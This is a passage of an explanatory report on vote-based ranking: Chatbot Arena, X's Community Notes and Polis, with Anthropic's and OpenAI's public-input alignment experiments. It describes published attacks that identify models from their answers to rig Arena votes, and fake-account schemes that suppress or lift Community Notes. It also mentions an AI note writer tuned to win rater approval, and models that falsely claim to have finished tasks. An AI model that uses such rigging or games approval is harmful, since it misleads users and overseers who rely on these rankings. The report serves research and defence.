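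Cohere's complaint was also about legitimacy. The company learned of the private tests only after it asked Arena why its model appeared so rarely. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had run any. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. Small developers had less reason to trust the ranking if they didn't know that they could test versions privately, as Meta did.

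The tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 30 per cent combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. There was little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of voters, but Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard results correlate closely with the Arena ranking.

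Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would also label the published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

### Rigging the votes

An attacker could also cast dishonest votes, but first has to find out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, showed that this is easy. The researchers sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained a simple program on the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, the program could recognise most models more than 95 per cent of the time. The attacker can then vote for the target model whenever it appears.

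Huang and colleagues simulated the attack on Arena's past votes. Moving a leading model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts because that model appeared in only a small share of battles. Without any defences, the main expense would be about $440 to build the detector. A company promoting its own model would find the attack easier, since it could identify the model's answers on Arena by checking them against its own records.

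*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Because the scores are all linked, a vote can help a model that isn't in the battle. An attacker trying to overtake a rival can vote against models that the rival usually beats, which makes the rival's past wins count for less. In an idealised simulation, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about four places when the attacker voted only in battles that included the model, and by about ten when the attacker manipulated every battle. The attack also worked on a version of the ranking that adjusted for length.

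Arena already had bot detection, vote limits and a filter for answers that reveal a model's name, and it agreed to add logins and reCAPTCHA. Huang and colleagues also suggested rejecting repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to train a new detector for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. At that price, climbing from fifth to first would cost about $450,000. But Min and colleagues built a detector that worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so a skilled attacker might pay much less.

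Statistical checks catch attackers who always abstain when the target is absent, because their votes form a regular pattern. Suspending such users removed about 80 per cent of the gain. Attackers who vote like everyone else in the other battles are much harder to spot. Huang and colleagues proposed adding random errors to the published scores so that anyone who copied them would stand out, but large errors would also mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues' best attacks still gained six or seven places after unlikely votes were discarded.

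Both attacks were simulations, and in early 2025 Arena said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### The ranking in 2026

The leading models now have similar scores. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, the same score as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. By the formula, the first-placed model would beat the seventh only about 53 per cent of the time. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

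Small gaps between scores make a ranking easy to change, even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes could change which model came top, both in the main ranking and in separate ones for images, web design, search and longer conversations. The two Claude models might have identical scores because the newer one is no better at answering what people type into a chat window, or because voters can't see the improvement.

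Arena has also become a large business. It raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Some of that revenue comes from AI developers whose models Arena ranks. When it became a company, Arena promised to stay neutral and said its business depended on the community's trust.

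Chatbot Arena now measures things that a vote on a single answer can easily miss. In a test of more than 80 models, individual models clearly challenged between 2 and 91 per cent of nonsensical questions. A new alignment ranking measures whether models take actions users did not request, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task.

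## Community Notes: ranking by agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". Unlike Chatbot Arena, which counts every vote equally, Community Notes takes account of who agrees with whom. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. This is the largest use so far of bridging-based ranking, which ranks items by such agreement rather than by total support.

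Twitter (now X) started the system as Birdwatch in January 2021, and at first a simple majority of raters decided which notes succeeded. But volunteers tend to rate notes by their political opponents as unhelpful, so the result could depend on which side had more raters, according to earlier studies cited in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). The company switched to bridging on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. Most of what outsiders know about bridging comes from X, because it publishes its code and ratings.

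### How the score works

A "Helpful" rating counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. A computer then finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings through this formula:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful in general. The rater intercept is how lenient one rater is, and the note intercept is the helpfulness score that decides whether the note appears. Each rater and note also has a viewpoint, a position on a single line with zero in the middle. The formula predicts a higher rating when a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, because the product of their viewpoints is positive, and a lower rating when they are on opposite sides.

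Volunteers never state their politics. The computer infers their viewpoints from their ratings alone, placing people who rate the same notes the same way close together on a line. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a study of 13 countries in which this line matched the left-right divide.

X shows a note if its intercept is above 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. X repeats the calculation every hour, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

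Suppose every rater on the left has a viewpoint of −1 and every rater on the right has a viewpoint of +1, and ignore the global mean and leniency for now. All nine raters on the right like Note A, but none of the three on the left do. The formula fits these ratings exactly if the note has an intercept of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5, because it then predicts 0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for the right and 0.5 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for the left. Six out of ten raters on each side like Note B. Support is the same on both sides, so the note's viewpoint is 0 and its intercept is 0.6. Note B ranks higher because its intercept is larger, even though 75 per cent of raters like Note A and only 60 per cent like Note B.

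In this simple case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' support rates, however many people each side has. If another 900 people on the right liked Note A, its total support would rise above 99 per cent, but its intercept would still be 0.5. The intercept wouldn't change because the viewpoint term already predicts that people on the right will like the note.

Real scores are lower because the formula also subtracts the global mean. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on its full data and got a global mean of 0.17. With that mean, and if the raters' leniency averages zero, Note A scores 0.33 and Note B scores 0.43, so only Note B passes the threshold.

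The calculation also penalises large values, which is known as regularisation and limits the effect of a few stray ratings. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03). As Chuai and colleagues explain, the calculation therefore attributes as much as possible to viewpoints, and only the remaining support raises the note's intercept. The penalty also keeps a note with few ratings near zero, even if everyone likes it. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

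### The case for bridging

Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn made the general case for such systems in a 2023 paper. Any ranking steers people's attention. One that rewards whatever provokes the most reaction tends to favor posts that set one side against the other, and people who want attention learn to write them. A ranking that rewards support from both sides gives them a reason to write something their opponents can accept. Ovadya and Thorburn saw uses for this in social media feeds, online consultations and face-to-face deliberation. They wanted people to disagree more productively.

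Bridging also reduces the influence of one kind of confident noise, because a campaign gains little by recruiting more people who already agree with it. If the UK government had scored its copyright consultation with a bridging formula that treated the creative industries and the technology sector as the two camps, thousands of extra template letters from artists would barely have changed the score.

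The artists might reasonably have objected, because the technology sector sent far fewer responses and the formula would have given it about as much weight as everyone else together. People who think numbers should matter have a reason to reject a bridged result, even if nobody has manipulated it.

The incentive to write for both sides has had a limited effect on X. Andreou and Sirivianos matched notes to their authors and found that 71 per cent of notes fell on the same side as their author, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Among raters clearly on one side, 9.4 per cent wrote notes close to the centre.

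### Most notes never appear

Of the 1.85 million notes in X's data in January 2025, X was showing 7.9 per cent, raters had rejected 4.0 per cent, and 88.1 per cent were waiting for more ratings, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). *Briefing* (2026), by the misinformation researcher Renée DiResta and two journalists, reported that the share waiting was still 88 per cent in October 2026.

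*Needs More Ratings* examined about 530,000 waiting notes that had passed every other test in X's main calculation. A third of them would have reached the threshold if more people had rated them in the same way. Others are waiting because only one side likes them, as the rule intends. But Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74 per cent of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it.

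The chance of success depends heavily on the topic. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by keyword and measured how far each topic's notes lay, on average, from the centre of the left–right line:

| Topic | Average distance from centre | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
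| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |

Across all topics, X showed 10.9 per cent of the notes in this data, which excluded notes with fewer than five ratings. People on both sides dislike scams, so notes exposing them easily win support from both.

When X does show a note, it often comes late. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026), a study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found that the median note got its first verdict about six hours after it was written. One verdict in ten took almost two days. The delay after the original post is longer still, because these times are measured from when the note was written.

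A displayed note can also stop being shown, because X keeps recalculating its score for two weeks. Chuai and colleagues found that this happened to 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes (30.2 per cent). Displaying a note brought a surge of new ratings, mostly positive from people whose past ratings resembled the author's and mostly negative from people with the opposite record. Notes about politics or health, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

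This result has two possible explanations. The first ten or twenty raters may have given a false impression of agreement, which the larger crowd then corrected. Or partisans may have voted down a sound note once they saw it attached to a post by someone they liked. The ratings look much the same in both cases, so the data can't show how often each happens.

### Accuracy, sharing and trust

The notes that survive seem to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. That topic has a large scientific literature to cite, so the figure may be lower for notes on a new political rumour. It may also be lower on other platforms. The 2026 midterms were the first national vote after Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the US. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*,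 Mantzarlis (2026) found that some of Meta’s election notes did not check facts at all.

Miller and colleagues cite two studies showing that notes reduce sharing. One found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. The other found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Truong and colleagues are more cautious, especially about the first hours after a post appears. If a false post would attract 1,000 reposts, 800 of them before the note arrives, a 46 per cent cut in the remaining 200 prevents 92 reposts, or about 9 per cent of the total.

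Readers also trust the notes more than plain warning labels. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the explanation in each note, citing an experiment that compared notes with generic misinformation flags. DiResta argues in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that people who distrust official institutions may accept a correction from a crowd even if they would reject the same correction from a professional fact-checker.

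### Voting good notes down

Requiring support from both sides gives each side something close to a veto. Truong and colleagues measured how easily dishonest raters could use it. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true helpfulness score, and generated 1.8 million ratings in a pattern that matched X's real data. They ran X's published code on these ratings and compared the notes it selected with those it should have selected.

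Even with honest raters, the code hid at least 30 to 40 per cent of the good notes. The cause seems to be a shortage of ratings, because the code hid only 1.3 per cent of the good notes when Truong and colleagues had every rater rate every note in a smaller test.

The researchers then added bad raters who deliberately marked good notes as unhelpful. When about 12 per cent of all raters did this every time, the code hid every good note and showed only poor ones. X filters out people whose ratings match the final result less than two-thirds of the time, which worked well while bad raters were few. Beyond about 12 per cent, they shifted the results so far that their own ratings passed the filter.

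In the simulation, raters who targeted only notes with one political slant could suppress nearly all of them while leaving the rest untouched. This took between 5 and 19 per cent of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side. Even 5 per cent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be about 58,000 people, so taking over the whole system would require a large effort. Suppressing a particular note takes far fewer people, because an attacker only has to outweigh those who rated that note. The simulation can't show how many real raters behave this way.

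Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that a group of X users tried to remove corrections from posts by the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others tied to the party during the 2024 British general election. Using five accounts, they wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97 per cent of the corrective notes on the same posts. An unusually high proportion of notes on 84 posts then lost their "Helpful" status.

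Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and some of their objections to the notes were correct. It is also hard to say how many notes would have survived without these accounts, since Chuai and colleagues found that notes on political posts and on posts by influential accounts disappear more often anyway. But many notes sit just above the threshold, where a few votes can matter.

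### Faking agreement between camps

An attacker can also try to push a bad note up. In an ordinary vote, this takes only enough fake accounts. Under bridging, the accounts must also appear to come from opposing camps, which is harder, but Selvam and colleagues showed that it is still possible. The formula infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and raters choose which notes to rate and how. Someone who controls several accounts can therefore give them histories that look like those of political opponents, and the formula then counts their later agreement as real bridging. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus.

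The researchers tested the idea on a copy of X's data, not on the live site. Among recent notes that scored below the median and already had at least ten ratings, up to 10.7 per cent could pass the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The figure was 7.0 per cent if the fake accounts could reach only the range of viewpoints that accounts had reached in the researchers' simulation. Notes that raters had already scored as clearly unhelpful could not be lifted with so few ratings. In unusual cases, a "Not Helpful" vote could raise a note's score because it changed the formula's estimate of the note's viewpoint.

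The researchers put the cost of lifting one note at about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers, since X requires a verified number for each account. The estimate covers only the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly vote together, checks each score again without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side. An attacker who reused the same accounts on many notes would become easier to catch. A planted note would also attract new raters once it appeared, and they might vote it down through the same re-rating that lets partisans remove a good note.

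X added a further check in response to the study. X sometimes asks volunteers to rate particular notes, through notifications or a "Needs Your Help" feed. The new check recalculates a note's score from these solicited ratings alone, and X does not show the note if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. Attackers can still rate any note, but they can't choose which notes X asks them about. If X asked a random 1 per cent of raters about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost to about $3,000. The check can only block notes, so it doesn't help a good note that partisans have voted down.

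Five of the seven people who wrote the study work for X or interned there. This probably helped them get the fix into the live system, and they published results unfavorable to X's product. But X has an interest in showing that it has solved the problem, and the hundredfold increase is calculated from the study's cost model.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI programs that propose notes. Human volunteers still rate the notes, and they see a label on those written by AI.

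The AI notes did well at first. The R Street Institute studied 424,000 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4 per cent. X showed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of those written by people. Of the notes that raters either approved or rejected, they approved 88.8 per cent of those from AI and 68.5 per cent of those from people. On political topics, X showed 15.8 per cent of AI notes and 5.7 per cent of human ones. AI notes also cited more sources, and raters less often found them argumentative or opinionated.

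The AI writers' main weakness was judging when a correction is useful. Raters said the note was not needed in half of their "Not Helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42 per cent for human notes. In one case an AI writer correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke.

Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 X's own AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown to readers. By September, X's six AI accounts were writing 55 per cent of the notes rated "Helpful". DiResta pointed out that X had started the programme to let users decide what counted as misinformation. Outsiders must pay for access to X's data and its AI models, while X can draft notes in bulk at little cost. In June it generated about 240,000 drafts, of which about 3,600 became notes rated "Helpful".

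Miller and colleagues reply that the writer uses the same public interface and limits as everyone else, and that people keep the final say. They also argue that the writer adds to human work. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had only AI notes and 30 per cent had only human ones.

Human control is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because X tunes its AI note writer to predict what raters will approve. X trains one of its models on notes that people found helpful, skips most posts that seem unlikely to earn a successful note, and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor. Meta did something similar with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. Bridging makes such tuning less harmful, since a note must win approval from both camps. But the tuned writer may skip contested posts, which are often where readers most need a correction.

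### Which divide to bridge

Disputes about AI risk may not follow party lines. Artists and programmers can disagree about training data regardless of their politics, and people who expect AI to transform everything disagree with people who think it's a fad. A system that looks for agreement between left and right could easily miss these splits.

Suppose 20 people, ten on the left and ten on the right, rate a note saying that AI companies should pay for the works they train on. Each side has six artists, who like the note, and four programmers, who don't. On the left–right line, six out of ten people on each side support the note, so its intercept is 0.6, like Note B's above. On a line between artists and programmers, all 12 artists support it and none of the 8 programmers do, so its intercept would be 0.5, like Note A's. With a global mean of 0.17, X would show the note in the first case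 and hide it in the second, even though the ratings are the same.

The algorithm finds whichever line best explains the ratings. That line is left–right because people on X mostly argue about politics, not because anyone at X chose it. If people rated only statements about AI, the algorithm would find a line that fits those ratings, which might not be the one the organisers cared about. X also runs separate calculations for some topics and groups of users, but each still uses a single line.

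Notes on AI and technology do relatively well on X, as the table above shows, and they divide left and right less than notes on most topics. This is weak evidence of how notes on AI risk would do. Andreou and Sirivianos found these notes by searching for words such as "ChatGPT", "AI" and "deepfake", so many of them probably just point out that a picture is fake. People on both sides can agree about that and still disagree about whether governments should pause the training of powerful models.

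Andreou and Sirivianos found that one viewpoint score per rater and note is too few for X as a whole. They refitted X's basic formula to 212.9 million ratings, adding a second score for each rater and note. To check that the second score did more than add flexibility, they used the enlarged formula to predict ratings they had held back. On a recent set of data, the second score reduced the prediction error by 6 per cent, and a third reduced it by only 0.3 per cent. They also estimated raters' scores from eight topics and used them to predict ratings on two others, COVID and Ukraine. The second score helped more than the first on both.

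They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The evidence for this is indirect, since they had no survey of the raters' attitudes, and part of the line may reflect region or language. If they are right, the second line could matter a great deal for AI, because many arguments about AI risk depend on whether to believe what companies, governments and scientists say.

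The second divide strongly affects which notes appear. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split left and right, X showed 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement across the second divide, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Adding the second divide to the formula would reveal that people on one side of it found these divisive notes helpful, but it would not by itself get the notes shown, because their intercepts would stay low. X would then have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser.

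Selvam and colleagues warn that extra lines could also pick up differences in taste, such as tone or humour. The formula might then reward a note because people who like jokes and people who don't both approved of it. Andreou and Sirivianos think the data now justify a second line, and X expects to add more as the data grow, according to its documentation. Polis, a tool for online discussion, instead sorts participants into clusters and then measures agreement across them.

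Small communities also have too few raters. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X showed 7.8 per cent of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9 per cent overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent, so the shortage of raters explains the gap. A specialised argument about AI safety would probably have the same trouble, because few people would rate enough notes on it and fewer still would come from opposing camps. Lowering the threshold would show more notes, but small groups are also the easiest for an attacker to imitate.

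### Agreement is not truth

If the left overestimates a danger and the right underestimates it, bridging makes it hard for notes that depend on either mistake to score well. But if both sides make the same mistake, the formula favors notes that repeat it. Carlini's readers in both camps, for example, might have approved a note that repeated their mistake about AI prices and rejected one that corrected it. Adding raters from more camps reduces a shared bias only if some of those camps don't have it.

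The opposite can also happen, when only one side accepts something true. DiResta describes a 2026 claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. It began with screenshots of the Associated Press website, taken while the agency was updating its figures. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none passed. Readers who saw the claim without a note might have assumed that nobody had found anything wrong with it.

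A well-supported note about a dangerous AI product could also stay hidden if one camp's members work for AI companies or admire them, and so rate it unhelpful. Early warnings tend to come from a few people who know something others don't. X's filter discards the ratings of anyone who disagrees too often with the final result, which removes careless raters but can also remove people who are right before everyone else. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a proposal to weight raters by how reliable they have proved, whether or not they agreed with the majority.

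## Polis and the AI constitution drafted by 1,000 Americans

On Community Notes, volunteers judge corrections to other people's posts. Polis, a free online tool from 2012, similarly lets people propose answers to an open question and judge each other's. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and Austria have used it in consultations. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic used it to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow.

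### How Polis works

The organiser writes a broad prompt and usually adds some opening statements, called seeds. Each participant sees one statement at a time and clicks agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also write statements of up to 140 characters, which Polis shows to others to vote on. Nobody can reply to a statement, so it is harder to start a quarrel or drag the discussion off topic.

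In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who helped to build the tool, explain how it processes votes. The software puts them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, where an agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Almost nobody votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.

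The software then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people differ most. People who vote alike end up close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and best separated. Community Notes uses a different calculation, matrix factorization, which does not form groups.

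The best-known early use of Polis was a 2015 consultation on Uber by vTaiwan, a public process for discussing new laws in Taiwan. After moderation, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained. The participants split into a group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance and saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve taxis, which a yes-or-no vote on Uber would not have shown.

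### Support in every group

Polis finds such common ground with a score known as group-informed (or group-aware) consensus. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

agreement rate = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

It then multiplies the groups' rates together. The extra 1 and 2 start every statement at one half in each group, so two or three votes can't give it a high score. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

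Suppose 98 people in Group A and 18 in Group B vote on two statements:

| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Total support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 89 of 98 | 3 of 18 | 79% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 69 of 98 | 13 of 18 | 71% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but Statement 2 ranks well above it because the smaller group also likes it.

Polis multiplies support across groups, which lowers the score of a divisive statement more than averaging would. In the simple case of the Community Notes formula, a statement with 90 per cent support on one side and 10 per cent on the other scores the same as one with 50 per cent on both, because both average 0.5. In Polis, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.25.

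The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement that 80 per cent of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable.

### Recruiting the 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. An AI grader compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and Anthropic trains the model on these choices. In 2023 Anthropic's staff chose the principles, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. To see what the public would choose, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that promotes public input into AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

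A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not also match them by race. Participants had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because people in pilots without this filter had sent in confused or off-topic statements. The filter probably made the sample overrepresent people interested in AI. The researchers expected little distortion because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but that is a much weaker condition than having talked about AI in the past month.

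The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's principles. They changed Polis so that participants had to vote 30 times before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

Only 275 statements remained after moderation. CIP alone decided which to remove, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and reworded some instead of deleting them.

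The researchers acknowledge that some of these decisions were debatable. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no means of doing so. But whether an AI should report its users is a serious question about values, and it becomes a practical one once a model can send email.

Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The average consensus score was 0.64. The researchers wanted the public text to contain as many separate ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95, so they took the highest-ranked statements until they reached that number, which gave a cut-off of 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches this score if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72.

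The researchers then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic said in its 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* that it was unsure about the merging. Keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better by giving more weight to ideas that many people sent in.

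About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's principles more often described behaviour to avoid.

The high cut-off kept out contested values. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both divided the groups, so neither was included. The public constitution therefore gives no guidance on how to weigh the two, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

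*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. This objection is only partly fair, because a majority in the larger group could not push a statement through over the smaller group's opposition. But the formula protects only the groups the software finds. If 10 per cent of each group strongly object to a statement and everyone else agrees, it scores about 0.81 and goes in. A small minority scattered across both groups, such as people with a particular disability, would have no veto.

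### The model trained on the public text

Anthropic then trained two models, Public and Standard, that differed only in their constitutions. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time. In the tests, paid raters also chatted with two models at once and picked the better answer, which gave scores on the same scale as Chatbot Arena's.

| Test | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
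| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules did not make the model less capable. Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference. The gap is small, since a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but the text discusses it as harmlessness.

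The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The Public model was less biased than the Standard one on all nine dimensions tested, including disability, which the public text covered in more detail. Anthropic described the difference as clear but small.

The Public model also answered more directly when there was good evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the Standard model declined to answer. The Public model refused political opinion questions more often, so its answers matched those of every political group less well, by two to three percentage points.

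None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. Anthropic had also trained both models on the same prompts, even though some of the public's principles had little to do with them, and it called this a likely mistake. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had measured how well such a model follows any particular principle. The experiment therefore showed that a company can train a model on public votes without making the model less capable, but not that the model behaves as the public voted.

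### What the companies did next

OpenAI tried a different method for its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. In early 2025 it mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and that August it published *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices, instead of voting on rules. This avoids one weakness of Polis, since people who agree that an AI should be "balanced" may disagree about which answer is balanced.

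OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because the model had been trained on human preference data and could have been following those preferences instead.

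Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher reading the explanations noticed, for example, that people valued attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications of existing principles and changes to the principles themselves. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. One of its worries was that more permissive rules might enable large-scale political manipulation, a risk that a person judging a single answer would have no reason to consider. It didn't check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they meant.

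OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes many changes to the Spec since 2024 to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) went on to run international surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the sixth round, about eight in ten of more than 1,000 participants preferred AI agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this made them slower. CIP planned to use the answers to test whether agents behave as people want. According to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, it also passed the answers to a forum on AI agents that it had joined along with Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The companies were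 not obliged to act on the answers.

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, does not appear to come from a public process. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic's announcement says the company asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, and does not mention a public vote or survey. A Lawfare article treated it as an open question whether outsiders would ever have real authority to amend the text.

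The format has also changed. The 2023 constitution was a list of separate principles, which a crowd can write one at a time. The new one explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways and which aims take priority, so it would be hard to assemble from 140-character statements.

### Polis as a way to find ideas

A statement about AI risk can win support on Polis only if other people see it. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. The typical participant cast about 30 votes in four minutes, and only 8.5 per cent of participants came back later. Where organisers accepted most new statements, the typical participant voted on 15 per cent of the available statements.

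Early statements therefore have an advantage, because people who take part on the first day rarely see statements added on the third. Small and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested emailing participants about new statements. Organisers can also limit new statements, and in conversations where they let in few, the typical person voted on 93 per cent of the list. But this makes it harder for the public to contribute its own ideas.

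Moderators have a large influence too. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants wrote. More than half received no vote from anyone except the author. A few large conversations account for much of this; in the typical conversation, nearly nine in ten statements reached at least one other person. But organisers would most want help finding rare ideas in large conversations. Participants don't learn whether moderators rejected their statement, and the published data doesn't record when moderators removed one.

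The rejected statements that had already collected votes drew more passes than other statements in the same conversation, but not significantly more disagreement. Some were probably badly written, though people also pass on a statement when they don't know enough to judge it.

This matters because passes also affect how often Polis shows a statement. The software picks each participant's next statement at random, with a probability proportional to this priority:

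priority = [agreement rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−n/5))]²

Here n is the number of votes so far, and extremity measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor helps new statements get noticed. It is 9 when nobody has voted, 3 after ten votes, and close to 1 after many.

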